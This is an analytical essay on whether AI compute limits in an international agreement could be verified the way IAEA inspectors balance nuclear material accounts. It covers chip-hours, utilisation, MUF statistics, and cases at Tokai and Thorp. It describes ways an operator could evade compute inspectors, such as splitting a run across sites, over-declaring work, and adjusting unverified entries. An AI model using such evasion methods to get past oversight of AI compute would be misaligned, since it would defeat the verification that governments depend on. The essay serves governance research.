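# Accounting for AI compute without a conservation law

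## Compute, chips and the limits an inspector would check

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, known as compute, and almost all of it runs on specialised processors in data centres. The most capable models tend to come out of the largest training runs, so several laws and treaty proposals use compute as a rough stand-in for capability. They limit the number of operations in a single training run, or attach duties to runs above some size.

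Suppose two states agree to limit AI compute, and a company in the first state (the operator) runs a large data centre. Every few months, the operator submits a declaration listing the models it trained, the models it ran for customers, and the chips and hours each job used. An inspector from the second state (the verifier) must judge whether anything is missing. The verifier cannot read the operator's files, because models, data and code are trade secrets and sometimes state secrets. It also cannot rely on the machines' own usage counters. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that the operator controls the chips that hold these counters, and that the tamper-resistant hardware needed to make them trustworthy does not exist yet.

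Nuclear inspectors face a similar job with uranium and plutonium. They compare the amount that should be present with the amount they measure, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is not clear whether compute could have an equivalent figure. The question is still theoretical, because as of late November 2026 no agreement known to be in force required a state or company to account for its compute in this way. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that month that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor even that, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that where regulations have included compute thresholds, in the European Union and for a time in the United States, the authorities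 have relied on figures that developers report themselves.

### The units

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's widely used H100 has 80 billion transistors. Developers wire many accelerators together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, puts the scale of frontier development near hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

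People often confuse FLOP, an amount of computation, with FLOP/s, a speed. The difference is like that between kilometres and kilometres per hour. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, typically an addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, required reports on models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations in total. Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100, can do at most 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a single A100 would need about 10,000 years to do 10²⁶ operations.

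That speed comes with a condition attached, the number format: how many bits the chip spends on each number, and whether it stores fractions or only integers. Kimpson and colleagues list the A100's peaks, which run from 19.5 trillion operations per second for 32-bit floating-point numbers to 624 trillion for 8-bit integers, a spread of 32 to 1 on the same piece of silicon. So peak capacity, the highest rate a chip can reach, only means something together with a format. A verifier who assumes 16-bit work on a machine that is quietly doing 8-bit work will be wrong by a factor of two. (Integer operations are not FLOP at all, strictly speaking. The executive order covered "integer or floating-point operations", which closed that gap.)

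Real workloads fall short of peak capacity because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or each other. A workload's utilisation is the share of peak capacity it achieves. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the programmers' skill, and that training commonly achieves about 50%.

Utilisation is measured in two ways because chips often repeat calculations. During training, recomputing an intermediate result can be quicker than fetching the stored one. Model operations are those the workload's mathematics requires, while hardware operations are all those the chip executes, including repeats. If a run requires 3.0 × 10²⁶ model operations and the chips repeat a fifth of them, the hardware executes 3.6 × 10²⁶. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is model operations as a share of the peak, and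 hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) is hardware operations as a share of the peak. Power readings reflect hardware operations, because repeated calculations also use electricity.

The cloud industry mostly avoids these complications by billing in chip-hours. One chip-hour is one accelerator available for one hour, whatever it does. Baker and colleagues use a price of $2 per H100-hour. Chip-hours are easy to count but are a poor measure of work done, because across the range of utilisation above, the busiest chip-hour includes about ninety times as many operations as the least busy.

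Operators use their chip-hours mainly for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running the model over vast quantities of data. A frontier training run takes months. Inference is the use of the finished model. Processing each token (a word or a piece of one) takes a 70-billion-parameter model roughly 140 billion operations. Most accelerators can do either job, and the two have started to overlap because developers use inference to generate synthetic training data.

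### Undeclared chips and undeclared work

An operator's declaration can omit chips that the verifier doesn't know about, or work done on chips that it does. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate subgoals of verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, draw much the same distinction between locating chips and checking what located chips do.

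The two problems call for different evidence. Hidden chips are physical objects made in factories, so the verifier can look for them with production figures, shipping papers, serial numbers and site visits. Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and a covert site may be hard to find.

A verifier can't detect hidden work on known chips by counting them, because a chip that trained a forbidden model in March looks the same in April as one that spent March answering customers' questions. In its *Summary* of the same report, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which employs the authors, gives the example of a state that says it uses its chips only for inference, a claim other states need some way to check. The *Summary* suggests logs of chip activity, outside measurements such as power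 draw, and re-execution, in which the verifier reruns part of the declared work on trusted hardware to see whether it gives the reported result.

Re-execution matters because an operator can hide work by declaring too much as well as too little. If it claims to have run a legitimate job five times but ran it only once, it can use the compute declared for the other four runs on something else. Baker and colleagues list this trick and a subtler one, in which the operator pads the code with computations that don't affect the result and never executes them. Declared work can therefore count towards the account only once the verifier has checked it.

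Some rules require inspectors to answer only one of the two questions. To enforce a cap on the number of chips a state may own, they only need to search for hidden chips, because the cap doesn't restrict what the chips do. A limit on training requires answers to both, and a cheat will naturally target the weaker check or split the job. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, an operator could do 6 × 10²⁵ at a secret site and 6 × 10²⁵ in unexplained hours at a declared one, exceeding the limit in total but not at either site. Baker and colleagues suggest adding a buffer, for instance by setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit. Scher and Thiergart worry about splitting on a larger scale. As methods for training across distant sites improve, many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites.

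### Why proposals count compute

Compute is one of several ingredients of AI, and a treaty could in principle keep accounts of a different one. In Appendix B.1 of their paper, Baker and colleagues compare the candidates by how specialised each is to large-scale AI and how large its physical footprint is. A verifier who monitors a general-purpose resource ends up looking into a lot of unrelated activity, and a resource with a small footprint is easier to hide.

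High-end AI chips do fairly well on both counts. Training data does badly on the second because a dataset takes up little space. People also use similar text collections for small models. Algorithms are quite specialised but take up almost no room. Researchers are somewhat specialised, but they also do other work and have private lives. Water is useful for nearly everything, and some data centres hardly consume any.

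Electricity comes closest. A big data centre needs a conspicuous power supply, often with its own substation, and its consumption per square metre is unusually high. But everyone else uses electricity too, and an operator could spread its chips over many buildings to make each one look ordinary.

These ratings are verbal judgements ("relatively", "somewhat"), and most have no measurements behind them, but their order seems unlikely to change. They also depend on scale. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s. A rule covering clusters of a few dozen AI chips would therefore have to cover people's gaming computers too, and the argument from specialisation would no longer hold. This is one reason Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to thousands of high-end chips working for months.

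Ansari, following earlier writers, credits compute with three advantages: outsiders can detect it, governments can deny access to it, and regulators can quantify it. The first two plainly hold for chips and the buildings that house them. The case for the third is weaker because it is about operations, and the operations a cluster did last month have no footprint, even if the cluster itself has 100,000 accelerators and a very large one.

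### Two meanings of "compute accounting"

Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, use the phrase for estimating how much compute one customer has consumed on a cloud provider's machines. The provider knows how many accelerators the customer rented and for how long, so the estimate is a multiplication:

operations = accelerators × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × active seconds

A customer who rents 1,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for 30 days and runs them at 40% utilisation has used about 10²⁴ operations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes using this kind of accounting to audit the capacity that cloud providers supply to their customers, to enforce American export controls.

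This works reasonably well when the provider is honest and the customer is the suspect. But it doesn't show a regulator what the same customer did with another provider or on its own machines. It also can't detect a provider that is hiding something, which is the main worry between rival states.

Baker and colleagues knowingly changed the meaning. In their sense, the verifier compares the compute that a site's chips supplied over a period with the compute that verified, declared work used. Ideally the two are equal. If they aren't, the unverified remainder should be too small for a serious violation. Scher and Thiergart describe the same thing as a registry of chip activity, which a data centre uses to argue that it has too few unverified chip-hours left to have broken the rule. They call that argument "non-trivial" for most methods of classifying what chips do. This second sense, the comparison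 of sources with uses, is the one that resembles what nuclear inspectors do.

### An example site

An imaginary data centre has 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak capacity of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the declared format, and the inspection period is 90 days.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000 |
| Peak capacity of each | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Inspection period | 90 days (2,160 hours, or 7,776,000 seconds) |
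| Chip-hours available | 216 million |
| Operations at peak capacity | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Operations at 40% utilisation | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

The site is large but plausible. Its chips run at about half the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second that Baker and colleagues use for an H100, and 40% utilization is a little under what good training runs achieve. At $2 a chip-hour, the 90 days would cost a customer $432 million.

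Suppose the agreement forbids any undeclared training run above 10²⁶ model operations. An honest operator keeps the site at 40% utilization all quarter, repeats no operations, and declares 3.1 × 10²⁶. The chips could have done another 4.7 × 10²⁶ in the same period, more than enough for four forbidden runs.

Counting in chip-hours narrows this down, because once verified work has filled an hour, that hour is, on the face of it, not free for anything else. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 69 million chip-hours, or 32% of the site's total, so the operator has to explain a little over two thirds of its hours to rule out such a run. The share it must explain depends on how efficient the verifier thinks a hidden run could be. At 50% utilisation, the run would need only 56 million chip-hours, and the operator would have to explain about three quarters of its hours. At the full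 theoretical peak, it would have to explain 87%.

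## How a nuclear material balance works

The operator of a plutonium plant has to account for kilograms of material, much as a data centre under a training limit would have to account for hours of computing. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states without nuclear weapons don't turn civilian uranium and plutonium into bombs. Much of this checking is bookkeeping. The operator keeps an account of its material, and the inspectors verify it.

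### The balance

The account covers a set area over a set period. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a material balance area as one where the operator can determine the quantity in every transfer in or out, and the stock inside whenever necessary. The balance period is the time between two consecutive stocktakings, usually about a year.

A physical inventory is the sum of all the measured or estimated quantities on hand at one moment. The book inventory is the amount that ought to be there: the last physical inventory, plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out. Increases include deliveries and the plutonium that a reactor creates from uranium. Decreases include shipments, waste that the operator has measured and thrown away, and radioactive decay. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory minus the physical inventory:

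MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of the increases, Y the sum of the decreases, and PE the physical inventory at the end. The subtraction is informative because plutonium doesn't vanish between inventories, except through processes such as decay that physicists can calculate.

In its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, the IAEA (1982) uses the example of a simplified reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. Over one balance period, the plant takes in 40 batches of about 10 kg of plutonium each. It ships 18 batches of product of about 22 kg and discards 16 batches of waste of about 0.25 kg. So roughly 400 kg goes in, and 396 + 4 kg comes out. The operator empties the equipment before each stocktaking, which leaves very little inside. Suppose the measurements come out like this:

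| Term | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory (PB) | 0.6 |
| Inputs (X) | 400.9 |
| Product shipped | 395.2 |
| Waste discarded | 4.1 |
| Total decreases (Y) | 399.3 |
| Book inventory (PB + X − Y) | 2.2 |
| Ending physical inventory (PE) | 0.5 |
| **MUF** | **1.7** |

A positive MUF is an apparent loss and a negative MUF is an apparent gain, and honestly run plants report both. Whether a MUF of 1.7 kg is cause for concern depends on how accurately this plant can measure 400 kg of plutonium.

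The manual separates the observed material unaccounted for (MUF) from the true MUF, which perfect instruments would give. The true MUF includes stolen material, process losses, recording mistakes and any stock that nobody measured. So even a positive true MUF doesn't prove theft, because the plutonium may, for example, be stuck in a pipe.

### Items and bulk

Many nuclear sites avoid the measurement problem because their material stays in countable units. A fuel assembly, for example, arrives at a reactor as a sealed object with a serial number and leaves still sealed. The IAEA calls these sites item facilities, and they include most reactors and fuel stores. Inspectors count the items, read their serial numbers and check that each item is intact. MUF should be exactly zero in these areas. Any other value indicates a problem that someone has to investigate, such as an accounting mistake.

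Bulk facilities convert, enrich or reprocess uranium and plutonium, or make them into fuel. They handle the material as powders, liquids and gases, so the operator has to weigh, sample and analyse it. The IAEA expects a non-zero figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) from these plants even when nothing is missing, and it tests MUF statistically only at bulk facilities.

A site's category depends on the form of its material. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA classes the Canadian CANDU reactor as an item facility, although its operators replace fuel bundles while it is running. But it classes a reactor that burns pebbles (lumps of graphite containing fuel particles) as a bulk facility, even though pebbles are discrete objects that someone could in principle count.

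Item accounting has some statistics of its own, since a container can be present and empty. Inspectors who can't check every container check a random sample, and the IAEA gives a formula for its size:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of containers, β the chance of failure that the inspectors will accept, and D the number of containers a thief would have to empty. If a store has 200 containers holding 2 kg each, a thief who wants 8 kg must empty four. For a 5% chance of missing all four, the inspectors have to check 106 containers. The formula assumes that they always recognise an empty container when they test one.

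### How measurement errors add up

Measurement errors in a bulk plant are of two main kinds. Random errors differ from one measurement to the next, some high and some low, so they partly cancel over many batches. A systematic error stays the same through a whole series of measurements. For example, a scale that reads 50 grams heavy does so for every batch, and weighing again on the same scale doesn't reduce the error.

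Statisticians describe the typical size of an error by its standard deviation, σ. The square of σ is the variance, and the variances of independent errors add up. For n batches, each with its own random error, the total therefore has n times the variance of one batch. A systematic error repeats n times in the same direction, so the total error is n times as large and its variance n² times as large. The IAEA's manual applies this to the plant above:

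| Component | Batches | Systematic σ per batch (kg) | Random σ per batch (kg) | Systematic variance (kg²) | Random variance (kg²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 40 | 0.044 | 0.109 | 3.10 | 0.48 |
| Product | 18 | 0.082 | 0.191 | 2.18 | 0.66 |
| Waste | 16 | 0.030 | 0.052 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Inventories | 10 at each end | cancels | 0.002 | 0 | under 0.001 |

The variances add up to 6.68 kg², so the standard deviation of MUF is about 2.6 kg. The systematic error in the inventories cancels because the same bias affects the opening and closing stock, and the equation subtracts one from the other.

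For each batch, the systematic errors are at most about half the size of the random ones. Yet they make up 82% of the total variance, because their variances are multiplied by n² instead of n. Eliminating every random error would only reduce σ from 2.59 to 2.35 kg. Recalibrating the input tank once, halfway through the period, would instead reduce σ to 2.27 kg if the new calibration's systematic error is independent of the old one. The systematic input term would then fall by half, because 20² + 20² is half of 40².

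This σ covers only the measurement error of instruments that are working properly. If a clerk types 22 kg as 2.2 kg, MUF changes by almost 20 kg without any change in σ.

### False alarms and missed diversions

A MUF of 1.7 kg is unremarkable at a plant with a σ of 2.6 kg. The inspectors choose a threshold and raise an alarm if MUF exceeds it. They may raise an alarm when nothing is missing, or fail to raise one when something is. A higher threshold makes the first mistake rarer but the second more common, and only a smaller σ makes both rarer.

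A common standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detection, and the loss that meets it follows in a few steps:

1. Assume that the observed MUF follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the true MUF, with standard deviation σ.
2. If nothing is missing, the curve is centred on zero. Five per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645σ above its centre, so a 5% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at 1.645σ.
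3. If an amount M is missing, the same curve is centred on M. For 95% of it to lie above the threshold, M must be 1.645σ higher than the threshold.
4. So M = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ.

The smallest loss that the test detects 95% of the time is 3.29σ, or 8.5 kg at the example plant. The test detects smaller losses less often, and it detects a loss equal to the threshold, 4.3 kg at this plant, half the time.

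These percentages are a convention rather than a mathematical requirement. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) traces them to 1970s guidelines from an IAEA advisory group, which asked for 90 to 95% detection with 5% false alarms. Lyman, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thinks inspectors should tolerate more false alarms, much as airline passengers tolerate airport security. The IAEA, by contrast, describes the false-alarm probability in its glossary as generally very small and gives 1% as an example. Lowering the rate from 5% to 1% raises the loss that inspectors catch 95% of the time from 3.29σ to 3.97σ. The reluctance to accept more false alarms is understandable, because at 5%, twenty honest plants that each close their books once a year would face an average of one false accusation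 a year.

### A large plant

The IAEA measures success against a significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium this is 8 kg. The figure allows for material lost during manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction. With its threshold at 4.3 kg, the example plant would detect the loss of 8 kg about 93% of the time, which very nearly meets the IAEA's standard.

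But it handles only 400 kg per balance period, while a large commercial plant might separate 8,000 kg of plutonium in a year. The IAEA's glossary lists the standard deviation the agency expects when a plant closes its balance: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. The agency set these figures in the 1970s from operating experience. One per cent of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

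By the 3.29σ rule, inspectors at this plant can rely on catching a loss only if it reaches 263 kg, enough for about 33 bombs by the IAEA's measure. The alarm threshold is 132 kg. The chance of an alarm is 5% if nobody takes anything and about 6% if somebody takes 8 kg, one bomb's worth, so an annual balance at this plant is close to useless for detecting a theft of that size.

Better instruments are unlikely to make an 8 kg loss reliably detectable. That would require a σ of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the year's plutonium. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, laboratory analysis of samples from an item typically has an uncertainty of 0.1 to 1%, and instruments that leave the item intact have an uncertainty of 1 to 10%. The IAEA's 1% may be somewhat high, since the plant in its own manual achieves 0.65%. At 0.65%, the large plant would have a σ of 52 kg, and the smallest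 reliably detectable loss would still be 170 kg.

Real plants have this problem. Lyman cites a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Rokkasho, a Japanese reprocessing plant that was still in start-up tests in 2005. Assuming 1% uncertainty and one stocktaking a year, Miller arrived at 246 kg. Lyman takes this to mean that a loss would have to exceed 246 kg before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that plutonium was missing. That is somewhat overstated, because the alarm threshold would be half that figure, or 123 kg, which is still more than 15 significant quantities.

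The IAEA knew about the gap. For a time it used a more relaxed goal, derived from the same 3.29 formula, that reflected what it could detect at a given plant. It had dropped the term for this goal by 1991. Some observers saw this as a tightening of standards. Lyman suggests it may also have hidden how poorly the conventional method performs.

### Closing the books more often

The obvious remedy is a shorter balance period. In one week, the large plant handles about 154 kg, and 1% of that is 1.5 kg. The reliably detectable loss falls to 5.1 kg, below the 8 kg threshold. A shorter period also detects theft sooner. The IAEA estimates that a state that has prepared everything else could turn pure plutonium compounds into metal weapon parts in one to three weeks, so an annual balance might reveal the theft long after the state had built a bomb.

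Weekly balances are much less effective against slow theft. Someone who takes 8 kg over a year removes about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly σ. Inspectors can add up the weekly figures to look for a trend, but each closing inventory is also the next opening inventory, so the intermediate inventories cancel and the 52 weekly MUFs add up to the annual MUF. If all the error comes from one calibration that stays wrong all year, the σ of the sum is 80 kg again. If each week's error is independent, it is 11 kg, and the reliably detectable loss is 37 kg. Real plants should fall between these two cases, and even 37 kg is more than four significant quantities.

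Lyman reports that a physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including the time to clean out the equipment, so the operator cannot do one every week. Near-real-time accountancy avoids this delay by estimating the plutonium inside the running equipment instead of emptying it. The operator keeps detailed records of stocks and transfers, with their uncertainties, and gives them to the inspectors almost immediately.

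The estimates also have errors. Suppose the running equipment at the large plant holds 200 kg, and the operator can estimate that to within 1% at the start and end of each week, with independent errors. The σ of the weekly balance then rises from 1.5 to 3.2 kg, and the reliably detectable loss rises from 5.1 to 10.6 kg. That puts the detectable loss back above 8 kg, even though the equipment holds less plutonium than the plant processes in a week and a half.

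Inspectors also use containment and surveillance, meaning seals that show whether anyone has opened a container or door, and cameras on the routes by which material could leave. These provide separate evidence about whether plutonium left by a route it shouldn't have taken, but they don't reduce σ. If the seals are intact and the cameras recorded no removal, a MUF of 50 kg looks much more like measurement error, provided that they cover every exit.

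The operator's figures may also be false. A thief who relies on measurement error to hide the loss can leave the records truthful, and the missing plutonium shows up in MUF. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. But if the thief falsifies the records, MUF can come out at zero. To catch that, inspectors measure a sample of the containers and compare their results with the operator's. They then correct the operator's MUF for the difference, so that their estimate reflects measurements the operator doesn't control.

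Rokkasho combined most of these methods, and Lyman considered its system the state of the art in 2005, but he had seen no report claiming that it could meet the IAEA's detection goals. The system's designers said the most important factor in their success was "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, the state and the operator, which rival states can't count on.

### Three discrepancies

Several plants have had large unexplained differences. The figures below come from a paper in which Lyman argues against the plants, but he takes many of them from statements by the operators and governments.

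The first case is a factory at Tokai in Japan that made reactor fuel from plutonium. By 1994, its MUF had grown to about 69 kg. The missing plutonium was probably holdup, which is powder that sticks to the equipment and settles in cracks and corners. The operator, PNC, had worked with experts from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, on a system to measure the holdup in place, but its uncertainty was about 15%, or 10 kg of the 69. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the equipment, the measurement couldn't rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium, but PNC resisted. It agreed to shut down the plant only after a pressure group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the discrepancy public. The clean-up and new equipment cost $100 million, and in November 1996 PNC announced that MUF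 was below 10 kg.

Tokai also had a reprocessing plant, which had operated since 1977. In January 2003, Japan disclosed that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than the spent fuel should have contained. The shortfall was almost 3% of all the plutonium the plant had processed. This is a shipper/receiver difference rather than MUF, because it compares the quantity the sender states with the quantity the receiver measures. A few months later, Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes that had held the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay. That left 59 kg unexplained.

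In 2004, a pipe began to leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield. The pipe fed one of the two tanks where the plant measured its incoming plutonium. By the time the operator, BNFL, found the leak, 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel had escaped, containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. Several of the safety indicators weren't working, and the first warning came from the plant's accountants, who noticed an abnormal shipper/receiver difference in March 2005.

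The Thorp leak can be used to argue for or against material accounting. The plutonium hadn't left the site, and the accounts pointed to a physical loss from the process, which staff could then find. But a leak of almost 24 significant quantities went unnoticed for eight months. BNFL and Euratom, the European inspectorate, had said in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy was "fully operational" at the plant. After the leak, BNFL said that its accounting system was not designed to track material closer to real time. Lyman concludes that the earlier claim was a bluff.

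### Why every term needs a measurement

All of these cases depend on measurements of both sides of the account. Operators may be tempted not to measure waste, because it is dirty, variable and hard to assay. An operator could measure only the plutonium that goes in and the product that comes out, and assume that the rest went into the waste. The IAEA's manual calls this "by-difference accounting" and says it "results in a meaningless MUF."

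Suppose the operator of the example plant never measures the waste and simply enters whatever makes the account balance. With the figures above, that is 0.6 + 400.9 − 395.2 − 0.5 = 5.8 kg, and MUF is zero. If a thief removes 8 kg of product before anyone weighs it, the measured product falls to 387.2 kg and the waste entry rises to 13.8 kg, but MUF is still zero. MUF will always be zero because the operator has used the equation to calculate the waste, so it can't also be used to check for missing material. A data-centre operator would make the same mistake if it recorded as idle every chip-hour that its declared jobs didn't fill. The hours would add up even if a secret training run had used a third of the quarter's total.

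A dishonest operator can do something similar while appearing to measure everything. The IAEA calls entries such as discarded waste and nuclear losses "MUF tuners". If inspectors don't verify these entries, an operator can adjust them to produce any MUF it likes. A zero MUF at a bulk plant is therefore reassuring only if inspectors have checked them independently.

The same question applies to Japan's revised figures for the Tokai reprocessing plant. Lyman found it unclear how Japan had arrived at such precise numbers for the tubes and the liquid waste, since both are hard to measure. The 106 kg of plutonium reported in the waste accounts for about half of the original gap only if someone measured it rather than inferring it from the gap.

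## What conservation contributes and what compute lacks

Measuring every term of a material balance is worthwhile only because the plutonium is still there on the day of the stocktaking. A chip's operations can't be counted this way, because nothing remains of them once they finish. The lack of a conservation law doesn't by itself rule out a material balance for compute, since uranium and plutonium aren't strictly conserved either and inspectors still draw up balances for them. Inspectors must be relying on some weaker property, which compute might also have.

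### The argument behind a discrepancy

An inspector who treats a large gap in the accounts as grounds for suspicion relies on three premises:

1. Nuclear material stays where it is and remains what it is, unless a known process moves or transforms it.
2. The operator records every such change.
3. Someone can measure the stock without relying on those records.

If all three hold, the measured stock should match the recorded stock to within measurement error. A larger gap means a mistake, an accidental loss or a theft. An operator that discovers a theft can record it under the IAEA accounting code "other loss", which also covers accidents.

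The first premise is weaker than physical conservation. In a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. The reactor also burns up some of its fuel, and plutonium-241 decays even in storage. Operators record the new plutonium as "nuclear production" and both losses as "nuclear loss", much as they would record a delivery and a shipment. They calculate these amounts rather than weigh them. For a reactor, they start from the total heat it has produced, which roughly determines how much plutonium has formed.

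A calculated entry does little harm if its error is small and inspectors can repeat the calculation. Suppose a store holds 100 kg of plutonium, including 10 kg of plutonium-241, which has a half-life of about 14 years. In a year, roughly half a kilogram of the plutonium-241 decays into americium. An operator that forgot about decay would report that half a kilogram as a loss. If it accounted for decay but used a half-life that was off by 1%, its error would be only about 5 grams.

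There is a limit to how much decay the method can tolerate, though. If a thief takes an amount M of a substance with half-life h, and the stocktaking comes a time t later, some of the stolen material would have decayed by then anyway. The gap that inspectors can find is only the part that would have been left:

gap = M × 2^(−t/h)

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a month's delay in inspection makes no practical difference. If the half-life were one day, a 30-day delay would shrink the gap left by a theft to about a billionth of the amount stolen, and inspectors could miss it even if they knew the decay rate exactly.

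Material accounting requires missing material to make a measurable difference to the stock when someone eventually checks, which can happen even if the material decays over time. A computing operation is the extreme case of decay, because nothing remains of it to measure once it has happened.

### What inspectors gain from persistence

Because nuclear material persists, inspectors can get a second estimate of its quantity that doesn't depend on the records. Not every entry in the records has been checked this way. The IAEA's reporting codes distinguish quantities that the operator measured on site from those it copied from an earlier measurement or another site's label, and a copied label adds no evidence beyond the sender's claim. A reactor operator calculates how much plutonium its fuel contains, but the second estimate may come years later, when a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel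 and measures the plutonium. Such measurements revealed the 206 kg shortfall at Tokai.

Because material persists and each closing stock carries over into the next period, inspectors can also find material at a later stocktaking that they missed at an earlier one. If 3 kg of plutonium is stuck in a filter, this year's MUF is 3 kg too high. When staff change the filter next year and weigh the plutonium in it, that year's MUF is 3 kg too low, and the cumulative figure is correct again. The IAEA notes that plutonium coating the walls of fixed pipes may come out only when the plant is dismantled.

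When other methods fail, such as when a camera breaks or a seal is damaged, IAEA inspectors go back and verify the nuclear material itself. Some power reactors run for 18 months between refuellings, so inspectors can't examine the fuel in the core at every annual stocktaking. They rely on a seal until the operator next opens the core, and then they check the fuel.

Finally, the quantities add up across sites. A kilogram that leaves one plant should arrive at another, and the IAEA matches shipments against receipts, including those between countries. A plant that understates what it shipped risks contradicting the receiver's measurement. Diverted amounts also add up, so a state that diverts 1 kg of plutonium from each of eight plants has a full significant quantity.

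### Two identical halls

Suppose two data halls each have 10,000 accelerators of the same type. During September, the operator of the first hall trained a forbidden model, copied it to another site and wiped the disks. The operator of the second hall used its accelerators all month to answer customers' questions. On 1 October, an inspector visits both halls and may bring any instruments.

The inspector counts the chips, reads their serial numbers, runs a test program to check peak capacity, and measures how much power the chips draw during the test. The results are the same in both halls. By October, there is no longer any rate of computation to measure. Arriving in September might not have helped either, since Baker and colleagues warn that there is "no simple way to deduce an AI chip's rate of computation" from outside measurements.

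If one of two plutonium stores lost 8 kg in September, an inspector who weighs the containers will find 8 kg less in that store than its records show. This works because the closing stock depends on what left during the month. A data hall still holds 10,000 chips at the end of the month whatever they computed, so a correct count provides no second estimate of the work.

An inspector who overlooks a container of plutonium can find it on a later visit, but a training run that has already ended leaves nothing in the data center for the inspector to find.

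Operations can be added up across sites, so two data halls that each do half of a forbidden run have done the whole run between them. But what one hall sends the other doesn't reveal how many operations the sender did. Halls that train a model together exchange updates to its parameters. The size of an update depends on the number of parameters and the format, so an update that took ten times as many operations to compute can be the same size. A verifier can add up the two halls' declarations, but it can't check them against each other the way it could check shipments of material against receipts.

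### A week of idleness

The operator of the example site now reports that its 100,000 accelerators were idle for a week, and the inspector arrives the following Monday. In that week the accelerators could have run for 16.8 million chip-hours, enough for about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation. A forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations would take a little over four such weeks.

The operator of a reprocessing plant could also claim that the plant had been idle, and its unused operating time can't be saved for later either. But if the plant had secretly run, there would be less spent fuel in the pond, more waste in the tanks, and separated plutonium somewhere, and the inspector could count the fuel. A training run doesn't use up its data, and the operator can copy the data in beforehand and delete it afterwards.

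Unused chip-hours also can't be stored. Plutonium that a store doesn't ship this week is still available next week, but a data hall that sits idle for 168 hours can't work for 336 hours the week after. The opening and closing stocks of chip-hours in the material balance equation are therefore always zero, leaving only supply minus declared use. Because those zeros aren't measured, nothing the inspector measures on Monday can correct the operator's figures for the week before.

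To confirm that the chips were idle, the verifier needs something that was in place during the week. For example, it could put a tamper-evident seal on the disconnected power supply before the week begins and examine the seal afterwards, which it can't do with the chip-hours themselves.

Monitoring failures are therefore much more serious at a data centre than at a nuclear site. Inspectors can measure the plutonium in a store again after a camera fails for a week. But if a data centre's only meter fails for a week and there is no independent backup, the verifier must treat up to 16.8 million chip-hours as unexplained, and a more careful inspection later can't reduce that number.

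### Nuclear rates that leave material behind

The nuclear industry also has perishable quantities. Enrichment plants use centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope needed for fuel and bombs. The industry measures the effort involved, called separative work, in separative work units (SWU), and a plant's capacity in SWU per year. An unused centrifuge-hour, like an unused chip-hour, cannot be recovered.

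Inspectors can nevertheless calculate how much separative work a plant has done, because the work changes the uranium. The plant splits its feed into a product with more uranium-235 and "tails" with less. If F, P and W are the masses of feed, product and tails, and x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each, then

separative work = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

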